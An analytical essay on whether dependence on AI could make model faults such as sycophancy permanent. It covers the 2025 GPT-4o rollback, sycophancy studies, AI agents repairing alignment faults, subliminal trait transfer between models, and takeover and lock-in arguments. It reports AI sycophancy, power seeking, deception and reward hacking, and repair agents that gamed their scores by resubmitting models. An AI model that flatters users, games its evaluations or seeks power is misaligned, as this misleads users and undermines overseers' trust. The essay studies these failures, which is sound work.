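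The companies kept selling AI products while they delayed their most advanced models, so customers' reliance on AI could keep growing. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, and OpenAI began introducing a new GPT-6 interface in ChatGPT the same day, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

Claude Fable 5 was already on sale when Anthropic suspended it in June, but the company was obeying a government order. OpenAI acted alone when it withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, but it was only undoing a recent change. It would be harder for a developer to remove flattery that had been winning it customers for years while its rivals kept theirs.

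## Repairing a system without giving it up

Most of the costs described so far arise when people stop using a system or switch to another. A developer can avoid many of them by changing the model while people keep using it. If this works reliably, a society could depend on AI for much of its work and still correct the AI's errors. That possibility is the most serious objection to the claim that dependence makes errors permanent.

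### Why a model is easier to change than a keyboard

Replacing QWERTY would require millions of typists to learn a new layout. Changing the voltage of a power grid would require homes and factories to replace or adapt their appliances at about the same time. In both cases users bear most of the work and expense, and the total grows with their number. An AI assistant, however, usually runs on the developer's computers, so when the developer installs a corrected model, users get it through the same app.

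The cost of the repair is also spread across all users. If retraining and testing a model cost $50 million, that would be 50 cents per user with 100 million users and 10 cents with 500 million. In the timing model described earlier, correction was worth 200, but its cost eventually exceeded that. If a repair in place costs 20 and that cost doesn't rise with reliance, the repair remains worthwhile however long people wait.

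Central control also lets a developer deliver a mistake to every user just as quickly, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the April update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

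OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. The candid answer scores 0.4 higher overall if user ratings have 20% of the weight, but 0.2 lower if they have 40%. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

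The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy specifically. In a trial, a small number of users also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' impressions and released the update. The trial had measured approval, so a model that won approval by flattering people was likely to pass.

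Users soon found the model agreeing with their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI reversed the update within days:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
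| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
| 29 April | Finished the restoration for free users, with paying users to follow |

The last entry comes from a post by Sam Altman quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and none of them had to do anything to receive the correction.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. It would also give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

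OpenAI's rollback is strong evidence that a developer can correct a model quickly, but this was an easy case. The faulty version was only a few days old, few people had come to rely on it, and the previous version was ready to use. The previous version was also sycophantic, so the rollback reversed the increase in sycophancy without fixing the underlying fault. If every earlier version has the same fault, a developer can't correct it by rolling back and needs a new repair.

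### Whether newer models flatter less

Developers have had some success with such repairs. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that three models from 2024 agreed with users' opinions much less often than earlier models. They gave more neutral answers instead, some of which may have avoided the question.

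Comparisons across the industry are less encouraging. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning, and another AI model counted the arguments for and against that choice in the reply. Every model gave more arguments for the choice than against it. Among models released since 2024, the share of supportive arguments rose slightly, but the increase was small enough to be chance.

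Conlon and Schwardmann judged only each model's first reply, and much sycophancy appears later, when users push back. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations by having an AI model play a user who sent five messages and pressed for a particular answer. In one scenario, a user worried about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. Another AI model judged whether the assistant gave in, offered unearned praise or otherwise favoured the user without good reason. Of the failures it identified, 94% came after the first reply.

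Among eight models available in September 2026, the failure rate ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five failed in about half of the conversations or more. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to create pressure and, when a scenario had two versions, preferred the one that a DeepSeek model had failed. They also tested each model at only one point in time, so the results can't show a trend. Overall, the evidence shows that sycophancy is still common in 2026 models, but it doesn't show a steady fall across the industry.

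Pulipaka and colleagues also found that a developer could reduce the problem without retraining. They repeated the conversations with the models instructed to put accuracy first, and for four models they also tried instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth. In separate scenarios, they counted how often a model ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared about their feelings or situation, or overrode the user's choices. These failures appear in the table as coldness.

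| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: coldness | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: coldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Accuracy first | 7% | 42% | 3% | 15% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 25% | 1% | 8% | 1% or less |

A developer could add instructions like these overnight, as OpenAI did on 27 April 2025. But the researchers had tuned the third set of instructions to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The results also show that a hasty repair could replace one fault with another that users would dislike more.

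### AI agents that repair other models

Retraining a model usually takes researchers much longer than rewriting its instructions, and AI may shorten that work too. In March 2026 Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an AI agent that reduced sycophancy and other faults with little human help. A larger test followed in August, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten faults to correct:

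| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something false under pressure despite having the correct answer |
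| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Changes its answer because of a person's demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success and neglects the real goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small, openly published model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents shared their results for up to 48 hours. They could not train the small model to copy a stronger one.

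Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. For each fault, they combined the scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is low if a method does badly on any of them. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also checked the best methods on a test the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations, and on larger models.

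The agents' methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on the unseen tests. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Sycophancy was the hardest fault to correct. The winning method closed 68% of the gap on a test of flattering feedback and 33% on a test using personal disputes, but a weaker result elsewhere lowered the total to 26%. Agents can therefore find partial repairs for sycophancy, at least in small models.

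For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. The contest was uneven because the agents could learn from each result, whereas the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing or revising them. The agents' winning score was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised it. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both improved the score and passed the check for lost abilities. The comparison shows that agents can easily search through many ideas, but not that they are better researchers.

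The repairs may also have harmed the models in ways the checks missed. The repaired models scored lower on following instructions for all ten faults, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method would have failed Chen and colleagues' check only if the drop reached roughly 11 to 13 points, because smaller drops could have been chance. In another experiment, agents worked on ten faults at once in a larger model. The version with the highest score closed 65% of the gap on sycophancy and delusion, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check closed only 17%.

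A repair can also improve a test score without correcting the fault. When agents optimised a single test of prompt injection, they closed 71% of the gap on it, but the model did worse on a second test and its score on a third hardly changed. Using several tests makes this less likely, but does not help with faults that nobody knows how to measure. The later version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident in a repair. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

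The researchers also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model much closer to a commercial product. In about 60 hours, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. This suggests that a developer could soon produce some repairs in days, although the comparison covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct.

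### How a flaw can survive its repair

The most likely reason for a repair to fail is that the developer keeps training for approval. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction should help when people later regret being flattered, but Sharma and colleagues found that people who had adopted false beliefs often remained satisfied, so the new measure would still reward the model for misleading them. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that no one has yet established a way to prevent sycophancy during training.

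Business customers may also keep the old model. OpenAI's API offers fixed versions so that updates do not unexpectedly break software that depends on how a model usually responds. Suppose a shop's software issues a refund whenever the model's answer begins with "yes". A more candid model that begins by asking for evidence would break the software. The shop could stay with the fixed version, and keep its error, until OpenAI retired that version, since correcting ChatGPT would not change it.

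A new model can also inherit a fault from an old one. Developers often train models on text that earlier models wrote, or use earlier models to judge answers. If the old model prefers flattering answers, its judgments will teach the new one to flatter, even if no person rated those answers. Removing flattering examples from the data may not be enough to prevent this.

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that did not fit a strict format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. Before this training, the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time. After training on only the numbers, it did so more than 60% of the time. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way.

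The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not share the same starting point. Models that do share one have similarly arranged parameters, and training one to imitate the other's output pulls its overall behaviour towards the other's. A developer could therefore avoid this kind of inheritance by training a new model from scratch or using data from an unrelated one. The new model could still learn flattery that was visible in the text or judgments used to train it.

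Pulipaka and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Blank and colleagues that sycophantic agreement can pass between models through neutral data when developers train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This evidence is more direct than the owl experiment, which did not test sycophancy. Training on such pairs is a common way to train for approval, so removing obvious flattery from the data may not remove sycophancy.

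### What users got back after GPT-4o

Developers may also restore a fault because users ask for it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, it said that feedback from people who preferred the model had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI listed improvements to personality, more support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also planned to make ChatGPT less preachy and less likely to refuse requests unnecessarily. The announcement contained no measurement of sycophancy, so it does not show whether OpenAI restored only the warmth or some of the flattery too.

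In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes and agreed more readily with users' false beliefs. But Pulipaka and colleagues' third set of instructions made models less sycophantic while keeping them warm, so developers can at least partly separate warmth from sycophancy.

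The most direct evidence on GPT-5.2 comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest or whether to give money away, sometimes after talking to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. People preferred GPT-5.2 and were about 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again. Its advice also moved people away from their first inclination at least as much as GPT-4o's did, whereas one would expect it to do so less if it had become more flattering in ways that affected their choices.

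This suggests that OpenAI mostly restored warmth without restoring the flaw, at least for practical decisions. The evidence is weaker for the long, emotional conversations that many of GPT-4o's defenders valued. To settle the question, researchers would need to test GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the same set of such conversations.

The experiment also suggests that users want only so much flattery. When the researchers instructed the models to be more sycophantic, people found them slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues had found that people preferred an approving model to a disapproving one. Both results make sense if people like some validation but already get about as much as they want. Users would then put little pressure on developers to add flattery, but might still resist losing the flattery they already get.

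Even the ordinary models in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured the user's first choice, but their advice still moved people away from it on average, apparently because it contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. Sycophancy may therefore do less harm in practical decisions than in personal conflicts, and a developer would have less to gain from correcting it for practical decisions.

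### Copies that the developer cannot change

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot update copies that other people have downloaded. Discussing the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." The developer can publish a corrected version, but each person or firm running the old one has to choose to install it.

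Open publication also makes some repairs easier, because anyone with the skills and computers can retrain the model without waiting for its developer. Chen and colleagues, whose agents worked on openly published models, published their software so that others could do the same. A hospital could therefore repair its own copy even if the developer had gone out of business. But no one could make sure that every other user repaired theirs, and people who preferred the flattering version could keep it indefinitely.

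### Official powers to require a correction

If a developer will not repair its model, a government may be able to force it to. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require measures to reduce that risk. It can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can similarly require AI systems to be corrected or withdrawn if they present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

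The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have used them to order a correction or withdrawal. It's unclear whether ordinary sycophancy would justify such an order. The Act uses the term systemic risk for large-scale effects of the most capable models on such things as public health, safety or society as a whole. An assistant that slightly distorts millions of personal decisions might pose such a risk, but the Commission would have to show that the combined harm was serious.

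A regulator can obtain changes to a popular AI service under existing law, as Italy showed in 2023. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had given users more information and more control over their data and added an age check. The order concerned privacy and came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, when few organisations depended on it. OpenAI could also block access because it ran the model itself. An order to withdraw an openly published model could stop its developer from distributing it, but would not remove the copies people already had.

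## Whether cost alone can make an error permanent

Even when a developer could correct a system overnight or a regulator could order it to, someone still has to decide that the correction is worth its cost. High costs can postpone that decision for years. The claim that they could postpone it forever is much stronger, and rests on three premises:

1. Reliance on an AI system raises the cost of correcting it.
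2. That cost comes to exceed the harm that the people in charge take into account.
3. The cost stays above that harm indefinitely.

The Post Office's struggle to replace Horizon shows that high costs can keep a faulty system in use for decades. But a system that is too expensive to correct today may be worth correcting in thirty years, so cost alone makes an error permanent only if the cost of correcting it never falls below the harm of leaving it in place.

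A simple calculation shows how demanding that premise is. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that something makes correction worthwhile, such as a cheaper method, a scandal or a new government. The chance that the error survives for n years is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for 50 years, 13% for 100 and less than 2% for 200. With any fixed yearly chance, however small, the error will almost certainly end. It can last forever only if the yearly chance keeps shrinking. If that chance started at 2% and fell by a twentieth every year, the error would have about a 67% chance of lasting forever. An argument for permanence therefore has to explain why opportunities for correction would disappear, as well as why correction is expensive now.

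In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a similar standard. They argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself mean a permanent loss of human influence, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how all of these would stop being realistic ways back.

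### Who expects permanence and why

Clarke treats short-term incentives, regulatory capture and genuine ambiguity as causes of delay, and uses dependency and opposition to explain how it could become permanent. But the essay is not entirely consistent about dependency. Clarke introduces opposition by asking whether people would eventually seriously try to fix the problem, even if it meant costly retraining and some instability. Clarke's answer relies on opposition, which suggests that dependency too would only delay correction.

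Rohin Shah also expected lock-in to come mainly from dependency and opposition, but he did not separate their effects, so it is unclear whether he thinks dependency would be enough by itself. He expected the chance to prevent such a failure to come early, while AI systems were replacing individual workers, and thought it would probably be too late by the time they were replacing whole institutions.

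Carl Shulman's objection that the middle of Christiano's story is unstable applies directly to the third premise. Shulman expected people either to reverse the damage with the help of fairly well-behaved AI or to lose almost all control soon. He could imagine a lasting mixture in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI systems. But he did not expect a society to stay stuck with a flawed system it could still correct.

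Christiano conceded part of this, agreeing that once people could no longer steer society, their position would probably get worse quickly. He suggested that an AI takeover might follow within about a year. He also admitted that Part I of his story was misleading in this respect. He thought the worst example was its last sentence, in which human values survive as one weak force among many while civilisation spreads through the stars. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to prevent disaster.

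But he argued that the middle period could last longer. In the failures he considered most typical, people would know enough to stop AI systems from killing anyone or tampering with sensors, and would have other AI systems to defend them. He expected this protection to last for what would feel like a long time, then break down. Christiano and Shulman disagreed about the middle period's length, but neither argued that it would last forever. In a later comment, which a reader quoted under the essay, Christiano wrote that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in".

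Shulman's argument also depends on people being able to check the repairs that AI systems propose. Another reader pointed out that fairly well-behaved systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to build better ones. A system trained for approval might propose repairs that look convincing but do not work. Repairs are easier to check when people can measure the fault than when they can barely describe it.

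### Damage that remains after the correction

People can correct an error and still be left with permanent damage. Clarke's example is climate change. A power company that stopped burning fossil fuels while its rivals continued would lose business to them. Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010 onwards. Scientists did not reach a consensus on human responsibility until the 1990s. By the time governments acted, some of the damage was irreversible because the climate had physically changed, not because anyone depended on the damage continuing.

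The most plausible way for cost alone to cause a permanent loss is by delaying a correction while irreparable harm builds up, because the cost does not have to prevent the correction forever. Suppose a flawed system does 10 units of harm a year, 2 of which can never be repaired. If switching costs delay the correction by 20 years, 40 units of harm will remain after the system is fixed.

An approval-trained assistant could easily do irreversible harm to an individual. If it agrees with a patient's mistaken reason for refusing treatment, the patient may die. But a society can survive many such losses. To leave a society permanently worse off, the flawed system would have to help destroy something that nobody could rebuild. Flattery might do this indirectly, for example by strengthening a leader's mistaken belief that a war would be short, but there is no evidence that this has happened.

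### Populations that cannot go back

A system may also become impossible to give up because too many people depend on it. Clarke gives the example of the adoption of farming. Early farmers may have been worse off than the foragers before them, with more epidemics, harder work and a poorer diet, although researchers dispute how to interpret the evidence from skeletons. But farming could support more people on the same land, so after some generations a community could not have fed itself by foraging. It had probably also lost many of the necessary skills.

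Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valley can feed 1,000 foragers or 20,000 farmers. Returning to foraging would leave 19,000 people without food. The farmers could in principle reduce their population to 1,000 by having fewer children, but at a decline of 1% a year this would take about 300 years. During that time, larger farming communities nearby could take their land, as farmers in many places took land from foragers.

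Farming is probably Clarke's best example of dependence that lasted even though the technology did nothing to prevent people from abandoning it. Dependence made farming permanent, but not all of its harms, because people gradually corrected much of what had made it bad for them through better crops, sanitation and medicine. The correction took thousands of years, however, so a harm that is not permanent can still affect hundreds of generations.

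Electricity follows the same pattern on a shorter timescale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expect that eliminating it would cause deaths. Clarke argues that even an attempt that stopped short of total collapse would make conflict more likely and leave people less able to deal with other dangers. So even if a group were right that electricity does long-term harm, removing it might do more damage. But people can still change how they generate electricity, and many countries are replacing coal with cleaner sources.

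If food distribution and medicine came to depend on AI so heavily that people could not stop using it without mass deaths, the dependence would be practically irreversible. Even then, a particular fault in the AI would be permanent only if every attempt to repair or replace the model failed for as long as the dependence lasted.

### People who no longer want a correction

A flawed system might also last because it has changed what people believe or want. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) examines how this could happen without the AI planning it. Language models learn from people's writing and preferences, and people learn from the models. If each treats the other as an independent source, people can hear their own opinions repeated back and mistake them for new evidence.

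In the mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. They all keep making measurements that contain random errors but are right on average. The AI also takes in what people believe, giving their stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and people give the AI's stated confidence a weight of λ₂. After an opinion has travelled from the AI to the people and back, its weight has been multiplied by

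(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is below 1, the influence of old opinions fades and everyone converges on the truth as measurements accumulate. If it is above 1, that influence grows exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements grows more slowly. People then become increasingly confident in an answer largely determined by early errors, and the probability that they converge on the truth is zero. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are just above 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so having many users does not guarantee this outcome.

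The false belief is permanent in the model only if trust stays high enough. If a scandal permanently reduced the product from 1.1 to 0.9, the echo would shrink by a tenth on each round trip. Confidence that had built up over 100 round trips would take about 90 more to fade. People's own measurements would then prevail, because people in the model never lose that evidence but only give it too little weight.

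Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round they consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had summarised the group's opinions. On all four questions, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. On one question, the average opinion started near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at about 0.9. However, the simulated people received no new evidence from outside, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority. Real people might be much harder to persuade.

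For evidence from actual use, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages across about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downward at each of the three model updates the researchers could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of variety suggested a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

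These results are suggestive, but Qiu and colleagues do not know why variety fell after the updates. People can also discuss a narrower range of ideas without adopting a false belief or losing the ability to change their minds. So far, the case for permanent false beliefs rests mainly on the mathematical model.

If everyone stopped wanting a correction, its cost would hardly matter, because people would not make the correction even if it were free. The error would then be practically irreversible. But a minority that still wanted the correction and had enough resources could keep the error reversible, so the loss of will would have to reach almost everyone able to act.

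### Costs that stay above the harm

In the timing model described earlier, correction stopped being worthwhile because its cost grew faster than the harm. After that, correction remains unattractive as long as its cost stays higher than the harm, even if the cost no longer grows faster.

Suppose a flawed system costs a country 1% of its output every year, and leaving it would cost half a year's output once. If the country discounts future losses at 5% a year, the present value of the harm is 0.01/0.05 = 20% of a year's output. This is less than the cost of leaving, so leaving is not worthwhile. If nothing changes, the calculation will give the same answer every year.

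Whether cost alone can make an error permanent depends on how patient people are. At a discount rate of 1%, the same harm amounts to a full year's output, twice the cost of leaving. More generally, a one-off cost is finite while a permanent harm adds up without limit, so people who cared enough about the future would always be willing to pay to end it. A one-off cost can make an error permanent only if every later generation is too impatient to pay or cannot raise the money.

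Giving more weight to the future does not make leaving worthwhile if the ongoing cost of leaving exceeds the harm from the error. The insurer in the earlier example would lose far more each month by working without AI than it lost to the error, so it would have no reason to leave even if it cared equally about every future month. But this only explains why the insurer keeps using AI. Its particular error would last only if every repair and every better model also continued to cost more than the error.

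Research makes it unlikely that cost alone will make a fault permanent if people can describe and test it. Developers replace their models often, and a repair method, once discovered, can be cheap to reuse. Research could still fail on some faults, especially if each new model learned from the approval of people who had already accepted the error. Lack of knowledge, rather than cost, would then prevent correction.

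### Whether an error that is not worth correcting is still an error

If the cost of removing a system exceeds the harm it does, keeping it seems to be the right decision. One could object that the system has some disadvantages but that there is then no error to correct.

Keeping the system may well be right, but something can still have gone wrong, because the loss has to be measured against what people could have had by correcting the system earlier. In the timing model, an immediate correction cost 50 and prevented harm worth 200. If people wait until correction costs more than 200, they are right not to make it, but they are 150 worse off than if they had acted at the start.

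By the same comparison, the objection succeeds if no better system was available and working without AI would always have been worse, because then nobody lost anything by adopting the flawed system. If a better system was available but nobody could have known about the flaw, people still lost something, though no one was to blame. Even when correction is no longer worthwhile, knowing the size of the loss can help people decide how early to correct the next system.

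### Costly corrections that succeeded

Clarke suggested looking for historical cases in which the expected lock-in did not happen. In three well-known cases, people corrected something that millions depended on. The costs are estimates and cover different kinds of spending, so they are not directly comparable.

| Correction | Approximate cost | Time taken | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
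| Sweden's change to driving on the right | 628 million kronor | 4 years from the decision to the change | A single authority and a fixed date |
| Phase-out of the main ozone-depleting chemicals | $235 billion at 1997 prices, including costs projected to 2060 | 23 years from the treaty to the end of most production in developing countries | Substitutes, trade restrictions and aid |
| Year-2000 computer repairs | $300–600 billion worldwide | Mostly about 5 years | A fixed deadline and harm that fell on the systems' owners |

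In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters rejected a change to driving on the right. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963. Neighbouring Norway and Finland already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had their steering wheels on the left, which suited driving on the right. Early on 3 September 1967, traffic stopped, moved to the other side of the road and started again. The change cost about 80 kronor per resident. Car ownership was growing quickly, so waiting would have made it more expensive. Accidents fell at first because drivers took extra care, then returned to their usual level within about two years.

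Protecting the ozone layer required cooperation between countries. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the layer. In 1985, other scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a shared fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, and some of them could profit by selling substitutes.

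A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the Montreal Protocol's benefits at $459 billion, about twice its cost, without counting the benefits to health. But many of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well. The first correction was still worthwhile, even though it created a problem that needed a second correction.

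The year-2000 problem arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could treat 2000 as 1900. Organisations had to find and change the affected code before a fixed deadline. Some programmers expanded the year to four digits, while others made programs treat low numbers as years after 2000, which only delayed the problem. The worldwide cost was around 1 to 2% of one year's global output. Few serious failures followed, but some countries that had spent much less also had few failures, so part of the money was probably unnecessary.

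In all three cases, people kept the technology they relied on. Swedes went on driving, households kept their refrigerators and firms kept their computers. These corrections were therefore closer to repairing a technology than to abandoning it. They show that people can coordinate and pay for very expensive repairs, but not that a society will give up a technology it cannot do without. All three are also known successes, so they cannot show how often such attempts succeed.

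Correcting sycophancy would be technically easier than any of these in some respects, because a developer can change a model centrally. But sycophancy has no deadline, and it mostly harms users who may not notice it. Clarke suggests that people ignore warning signs that develop too slowly, and may have no time to respond to those that develop too fast. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica was alarming but still left time to act.

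### People who resist and people who defend the system

Jedlička criticised theories of gradual disempowerment for leaving out organised resistance, and also describes other reactions that growing reliance might provoke. For example, people who feel that a system limits their freedom may turn against it, and people who hear a prediction of disaster can act to prevent it. In the calculation at the start of this section, such reactions would keep the yearly chance of correction from falling to zero.

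Uneven adoption would also help, because countries that rely less on AI can keep skills and institutions that others have lost, and the others can compare themselves with these countries. But Jedlička does not estimate how likely effective resistance is. He accepts that a government could suppress an uprising and strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. He also warns that having escaped technological traps before does not guarantee that societies will escape the next one.

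The colonisation of New Zealand shows how much difference a determined opponent can make. According to Clarke, most early contact was peaceful, and the Maori came to rely on trade with the British for guns. Around 540 chiefs signed the Maori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. By 1848 the British were buying land on a huge scale, paying about NZ$225,000 in today's money for more than 30% of the country.

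Dependence on British goods made the Maori more vulnerable, but deliberate British actions made their loss of influence lasting. Dependence alone would have meant a high cost of doing without the goods. But the British also wanted the land. They broke agreements about its use, passed a law in 1863 that allowed them to confiscate it, and fought wars to keep control. By 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future, and the Maori have never recovered the influence they lost.

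Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider how someone might hold a chosen state of the world in place for far longer. They argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. It would need to preserve an exact record of the goals, carry them out faithfully and prevent anyone from disrupting it. This is the same Carl Shulman who thought Christiano's middle period was unstable. The two views are compatible because here a powerful institution actively maintains the stability. *what is lock in* attributes a similar idea to Riedel, who defined lock-in as a world with an AGI as its single highest decision-maker and values that never change.

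Finnveden and colleagues also list what has made earlier institutions unstable. For each cause, the table compares how an AGI institution could remove it with how ordinary reliance on a flawed system might affect it.

| Source of change | How an AGI institution could remove it | Likely effect of reliance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Dominate or include every rival | Little, while some countries rely on AI less |
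| Ageing and death | Use systems that people can copy and restore | Some, if AI replaces successive generations of staff |
| New technology or social change | Control which changes happen | Little, since developers keep replacing models |
| Rebellion from within | Employ only AI systems built to obey | Some, if institutions no longer need people's work |

Reliance on AI could make correction rarer by weakening workers' bargaining power and removing the staff who remember another way of working. But foreign competition and new technology would remain, and either could make correction worthwhile again. To prevent that, someone would have to control both deliberately. This could be an AI system acting to preserve itself, or a government or company using obedient AI to protect an arrangement that benefits it.
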